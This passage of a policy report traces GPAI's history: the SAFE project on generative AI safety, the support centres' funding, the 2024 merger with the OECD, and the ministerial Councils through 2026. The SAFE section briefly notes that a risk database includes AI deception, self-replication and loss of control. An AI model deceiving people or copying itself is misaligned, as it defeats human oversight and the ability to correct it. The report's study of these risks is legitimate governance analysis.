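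The reply is a good answer to anyone who expected binding rules. It does not explain why only two of 25 projects dealt with the safety of advanced AI, because testing models and auditing developers are also applied work. The OECD AI Principles already included safety, and the members approved SAFE without changing the mandate, so they could have approved more projects like it.

### What SAFE delivered

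After the town hall, the experts proposed Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE), GPAI's first project to span all four working groups. They wanted a standing team to cover aspects of generative AI that no working group handled and to answer members' questions as they came up.

Ministers approved the Work Plan in December 2023, but SAFE could not start until its host, a new support centre in Tokyo, opened in July 2024. Martinez and Cyrus Hodes, another GPAI expert, became its co-leads. They divided it into three tracks: the technical safety of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), the governance of their data, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The centre invited about 400 experts to apply and chose 18, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *SAFE Project*. The experts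 held their first plenary on 10 October, followed by seven working group meetings, and finished at the end of the year.

The AGI track produced an online database of about 80 articles on risks and solutions. Hodes and Corruble (2025) explain in *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* that each article on a risk describes the risk's causes and links to known ways of reducing it, so policymakers can see where research is missing when a risk has no links. One of the three main categories is misalignment, in which AI systems fail to follow human values and intentions. It covers deception by AI systems, self-replication and "potential loss of control".

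Hodes and Corruble also wrote about extinction, citing a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which nearly 58% put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5% or more. No GPAI chair had used such figures in the statements and declarations of 2020 to 2024. Money for the database came partly from outside GPAI, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, and from a school of government in Dubai.

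SAFE planned to identify safety work around the world, assess how effective it was, and present solutions to members. The database is a catalogue and mostly achieves the first of these aims. Hodes and Corruble advise organisations to consult specialists before choosing a measure from it. Their report seems rushed, since it has a placeholder where the database's web address should be.

The other two tracks shared a report, *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed the work of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The foreword refers to ten recommendations, but the final chapter has eight. Some are practical, such as having safety institutes share information about incidents and having engineers record AI failures as systematically as they record failures in other industries.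 Others are very broad, such as protecting human creativity as a human right.

The sixth is far more radical than anything in the ministers' declarations. It concerns agentic AI, systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision. Cortés and colleagues urged governments to "challenge companies to stop their developments". In the foreword they added that some researchers, whom they did not name, expected "a point of no return around 2027-2028" unless developers changed how they train models. Martinez, who in 2023 had only reported other people's fears of destruction, was one of the 2025 report's six authors.

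By then it was too late for the old GPAI to respond. The OECD's *GPAI SAFE project report* (2025) is dated 2 September 2025, more than two and a half years after the Americans asked for a quick analysis. The Tokyo centre did plan to continue with a project on agentic AI, which was in the draft 2025 Work Plan (GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center, 2024).

### Whose views count as GPAI's

Both SAFE reports carry a notice that GPAI and OECD members did not approve them and that readers should not take them as the members' position. The MEG's annual reports carry a similar disclaimer, so even Martinez's letter expressed the experts' opinions. Only the ministers' declarations represented the member governments' position, and they were the most cautious of these texts.

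Two of GPAI's best-known scientists have warned publicly that people could lose control of advanced AI, but they were speaking for themselves, not for GPAI. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, was a member of the responsible AI group in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio took part in GPAI's early work. Bengio also chaired the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), whose interim version came out in May 2024. The UK government published the report, which was not a GPAI project. Its advisory panel included scientists from China and Chile, neither of which belonged to GPAI.

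## The support centres, the money and the 2024 merger with the OECD

SAFE had to wait for the Tokyo centre because GPAI's experts had no staff or project budget of their own. They relied on support centres that individual governments paid for, and until July 2024 only Canada and France had one. Members' joint contributions went to the Secretariat at the OECD. When the Secretariat's hosting agreement was about to expire, the members merged GPAI with the OECD's own work on AI, and the experts lost their elected chair and their votes.

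### What the Montreal and Paris centres did

Most experts gave GPAI only a few hours a month, so support centres planned the projects, found partners and managed the work. CEIMIA, a Montreal non-profit founded in 2021, supported the working groups on responsible AI and data governance. A Paris centre at Inria, France's national research institute for digital science, supported the groups on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation, according to CEIMIA's *Activity Report* for the year to March 2024. Sophie Fallaha was CEIMIA's executive director, and by the end of 2024 Aurélie Simard held the same post at the Paris centre.

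CEIMIA also helped the host countries stage the annual summits. It organised nine sessions in Tokyo and seven in New Delhi for experts to present their projects to governments.

CEIMIA counted nearly 110 people at the 2023 Innovation Workshop, including 59 government delegates and 19 GPAI experts. That is about three officials for every expert, a good turnout for an event meant to interest governments in the experts' ideas. The experts themselves reported 80 participants, without separating officials from the rest. Their figure may have left out other guests, since the delegates and experts in CEIMIA's count add up to 78.

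One of the Montreal centre's five strategic objectives was to showcase AI expertise from Quebec and the rest of Canada. Canadian experts or organisations took an active part in 56% of the projects it supported.

### Who paid for the projects

The Canadian and Quebec governments announced the Montreal centre in September 2019. The federal government promised up to C$10 million over five years, and Quebec had already granted C$5 million to bring an international AI organisation to the city (Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada, *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création*, 2019). The two governments were also drafting an agreement to give Quebec a special role in Canada's delegation to GPAI.

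CEIMIA spread its project money thinly. By March 2024 it had invested a little over C$3.5 million in 28 projects, or about C$125,000 each on average. Other funders had added more than C$7.7 million, most of it from two GPAI members:

- The United Kingdom gave C$3.3 million for work on data justice and data trusts, and C$2.1 million for a database to support carbon neutrality.
- Singapore gave C$1.5 million for a project on privacy-enhancing technologies.

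Canadian money could therefore get a project started, but a large project needed another government to back it. Members' contributions to GPAI did not help, because they paid for the Secretariat. So the experts had a practical reason to keep asking governments to "adopt" their projects.

CEIMIA reported that 34 of the 50 outputs from its projects had a practical application and that it had met or exceeded its performance targets. These figures cover its own projects as well as GPAI's, and they come from an organisation that was looking for new sources of funding. They are reasonable evidence that the centre delivered what it had planned, but weaker evidence that governments used the results.

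### The third centre, in Tokyo

Japan proposed a third centre at the New Delhi summit in December 2023. Japan wanted it to support research on the Hiroshima AI process and gather evidence for policy on generative AI, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025). The centre opened on 1 July 2024 at the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), with Yuko Harayama as its secretary general.

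Harayama holds doctorates in economics and education from the University of Geneva and spent years on the Japanese government's council for science policy. In 2010 she became deputy director of the OECD's directorate for science, technology and industry, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Overview of GPAI*. She therefore already knew the OECD when GPAI joined it, in the same week that her centre opened.

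### How a hosting agreement became a merger

The OECD hosted GPAI's Secretariat under a memorandum of understanding with Canada and France, which was due to end in December 2023. Members negotiated a new one during 2023 but could not agree, according to GPAI's (2024) concept note of 26 June, which gives no reason. They extended the old arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024.

At the New Delhi summit in December, the members also accepted the Chair's proposal for a small working group on GPAI's future. Eighteen members joined at first, and the group met five times between January and May. It offered the Executive Council two options:

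1. GPAI could keep its governing bodies and move the Secretariat out of the OECD.
2. GPAI and the OECD could form a joint partnership on AI under GPAI's name.

The Executive Council chose the second option on 7 March. The first would have preserved the Steering Committee and the experts' votes, but members would have had less than four months to find a new host for the Secretariat, and they had just spent a year failing to renew the agreement with the current one. A joint partnership needed no new memorandum for its funding because the OECD's rules would apply, and this may have mattered more to governments than their opinion of the experts.

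The last steps were hurried. On 4 June the Executive Council approved a draft, subject to clearer wording on the support centres. One member then asked for clarifications on equal treatment and control of the budget. Officials approved the final text on 26 June and gave the ministers until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as approval. The hosting arrangement expired two days later, and the members announced the merger in New Delhi on 3 July.

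GPAI's ministers issued a declaration there that recalled their December 2023 promise to strengthen the organisation's "unique and independent identity". They kept the name, but the new partnership operates under the OECD's rules of procedure.

### The old bodies and the new ones

| | Until mid-2024 | Since the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Ministerial Council, once a year, with the final say on members and themes | Council, normally once a year, which gives broad direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions |
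| Officials | Executive Council, three times a year | Plenary, at least twice a year, which approves the work programme, reports and new members |
| Between meetings | Steering Committee of six governments and six experts, with votes | Steering Group of governments, centres and other stakeholders, which only prepares proposals |
| Experts | MEG, with an elected chair | One expert community, combining the MEG with the OECD's network, ONE AI |
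| Decisions | Consensus, or a vote if someone objected | Consensus of the member countries |
| Chair | One country, with an incoming and an outgoing chair | One or two countries, which the Plenary chooses each year |

The concept note includes no post equivalent to MEG chair. Whoever chairs the Plenary also chairs the Steering Group and the Council, so no expert now holds the position alongside a government official that Shields and Martinez held. The co-chairs of the expert working groups are observers in the Plenary, so they can speak but cannot take part in decisions. The support centres and the representatives of business, trade unions and civil society cannot take part in decisions either.

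The experts did gain access, as their working group co-chairs can attend the main meeting of governments and propose items for the Steering Group's agenda. Individual experts also no longer have fixed terms. But the expert community now has more than 500 members, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, compared with 150 in the MEG in 2023. It also includes government officials, and it has no obvious spokesperson because it has no elected chair.

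Governments also gained control over the conclusions of reports. Under the 2022 rules, the experts who led a project approved its final text. In the new partnership, the Secretariat drafts a report with experts and asks the Steering Group and the Plenary to comment on the outline. The Plenary must approve the finished text before the report can carry the GPAI and OECD logos. Since the Plenary decides by consensus, one government could hold up a report it disliked.

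However, the concept note lets experts and support centres run projects outside the official programme under a separate, "affiliated" brand. Members have three weeks to comment on a proposal, but the note does not give them a veto. Experts could therefore still publish an unwelcome warning if a centre or an outside donor paid for the work, since the partnership does not fund these projects.

### Lower costs, equal members and OECD control

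The OECD (2024) argued in its announcement that the merger would combine the two organisations' expertise and build "important bridges" between research and policy. The merged partnership began with 44 countries, which would all take part on an equal footing. The concept note also argued that members would no longer pay for two overlapping secretariats.

The merger saved members money. Each had been contributing EUR 54,000 to GPAI's Secretariat. After the merger, the money came mainly from the OECD's core budget, and the six of the 44 countries that were outside the OECD (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore) each paid EUR 20,000 a year. Their fees totalled EUR 120,000 a year, so OECD members were paying for nearly all of the Secretariat's work. The three support centres still depended on their own governments.

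Equal footing also had a limited effect on which countries took part. The merger brought in 16 more countries, all of them OECD members, so the share of countries from outside the OECD fell from 6 in 28 to 6 in 44, not counting the EU. But decisions by consensus protect a minority better than the old two-thirds votes did, because India or Senegal can now block a decision alone, at least formally.

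Consensus can also slow the work down. At the members' first Plenary, in Paris in November 2024, they discussed a draft work plan for 2025 with around 20 projects. Some OECD countries raised concerns about the timetable and about how the partnership was adopting the plan, so the members postponed the final version until after more consultations, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2024).

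The argument over expert independence depends on what GPAI's reports are for. If they are meant to change what governments do, it makes sense to involve officials in the drafting, because members could ignore the reports the old GPAI produced. If they are meant to tell governments about dangers that governments would rather not discuss, requiring every member to agree to the text works poorly. The affiliated brand reduces this problem, but members can more easily set aside a report they have not approved.

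### The Belgrade Council, December 2024

Serbia hosted the new partnership's first Council on 4 December 2024, and its science minister, Jelena Begović, chaired it. Serbia and Slovakia were to lead GPAI in 2025. Slovakia's position came from the OECD side of the merger, because it had chaired the OECD's working party on AI governance. Ivan Ivančin, a state secretary at Slovakia's investment ministry, represented the country at the Council. He said Slovakia wanted to keep its leading role in the global management of AI, according to RTVS's *Slovakia wants to continue leading global AI governance*.

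According to GPAI's (2024) summary of the meeting, Harayama, Fallaha and Simard reported to the ministers on the experts' work for the three centres, followed by Karine Perset of the OECD. No elected expert reported on it. The list of delegations includes the OECD's advisory committees for business, trade unions and the internet's technical community, but no equivalent body for civil society. Several delegations stressed that GPAI should strengthen its commitment to working with people outside government.

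The ministers agreed on the text of a declaration, although one delegation needed more time for its internal approval. They could not agree to mention UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. GPAI had reaffirmed that document only five months earlier, when it had fewer members, but the larger membership made agreement on it too difficult.

The Belgrade declaration was also vaguer about risk than the one from July, which had listed specific dangers such as malicious use. The ministers (GPAI, 2024) called the mitigation of risks "of critical interest" and put "risk identification and mitigation" on a long list of subjects for analysis, along with sustainable agriculture and biotechnology. They also confirmed that the organisation's name was GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty", and supported Serbia's efforts to build consensus on the new model, so the members were evidently still working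 out the terms of the merger five months after it happened.

### What the experts have worked on since

The centres kept up the yearly Innovation Workshop, which moved to France in 2024 and to Tokyo in May 2025. More than 170 people from 41 countries took part in Tokyo, and 44% of them came from government agencies. After surveying experts and others, the organisers chose four themes:

- AI in the Global South
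- how different countries' rules for AI can work together
- AI for more languages and cultures
- open-source AI.

The participants' proposals included a consortium to build datasets for neglected languages. The safety of advanced AI was not one of the four themes, though the group on open-source AI discussed tools for safe use.

The Tokyo centre's project on agentic AI dealt with safety more directly, although it was much milder than the call in SAFE's report to stop development. In November 2025 Harayama and Merve Hickok, a guest researcher at the centre, presented a plan to collect examples of how organisations use agentic AI, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025).

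The centre was still choosing companies for the survey in February 2026, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on Participation in the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Its *Report on the Tokyo Centre’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2026) says that Harayama presented the results of interviews with companies and other organisations to the Plenary in June. That was 19 months after the project appeared in the draft work plan for 2025. Case studies can help governments understand a new technology, but this was slow for a field where systems change within months.

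The experts have also taken up AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems are trustworthy. Speakers at the OECD's *GPAI expert workshop on AI assurance* include a researcher from South Korea's AI safety institute.

### The missing Bratislava Council

At the end of the Belgrade meeting, Begović said that Slovakia would host the next Council in Bratislava in late 2025. Slovakia still planned to do so in May 2025, when it described a GPAI summit for 25 and 26 November in the Council of the European Union's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2025). Ministers were to adopt a "Bratislava Declaration", and experts were to present SAFE in a session on safe and secure AI.

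The Bratislava AI Forum took place that week, from 24 to 26 November. It consisted of a high-level summit on AI, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD forum on education and skills, according to Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training. None of the three was a GPAI Council meeting. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists no declaration later than Belgrade's, and GPAI's Plenary had met in Paris less than two weeks before the forum.

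The GPAI Council therefore probably did not meet in Bratislava, and Slovakia's plan may have turned into the high-level summit. If so, GPAI's ministers went more than 14 months without meeting, and SAFE's experts lost their chance to present their findings to the ministers in Bratislava.

### Korea and Singapore in 2026

South Korea and Singapore became co-chairs for 2026. As with India and Slovakia in late 2024, and Serbia and Slovakia in 2025, one of the two countries belongs to the OECD and the other does not. The concept note does not require this, but it is a sensible way to show that members and non-members are equal.

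Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, and Bae Kyunghoon, South Korea's science minister, chaired the Council's meeting in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during India's AI Impact Summit. Bae said the discussion should move beyond AI's potential to responsible use and tangible results, according to DigitalToday. Participants agreed that it was important to make AI systems more accountable and to secure access to computing power.

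GPAI's (2026) summary of the meeting is just as general about danger. It includes safe, secure and trustworthy AI in GPAI's core mission but lists no risks. The ministers' priorities included further analysis of agentic AI and wider use of a system through which developers report on how they follow the Hiroshima code of conduct. Both the code and the reporting are voluntary. Other priorities, such as a toolkit to help countries use AI and a study of its effects on agriculture, concerned the benefits of AI.

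The ministers also welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as members, which brought GPAI to 46 countries and the EU. Every existing member had to agree to admit them. Applicants must show that they promote responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and in Belgrade the ministers had counted democracy among their shared values. Admitting Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, suggests that the members apply these standards loosely when they want GPAI to grow.

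The Plenary is supposed to choose the chair or co-chairs for 2027 at its last meeting of 2026. Its last meeting of the year was in November in both 2024 and 2025. It is unclear whether the Plenary has chosen successors to South Korea and Singapore yet.
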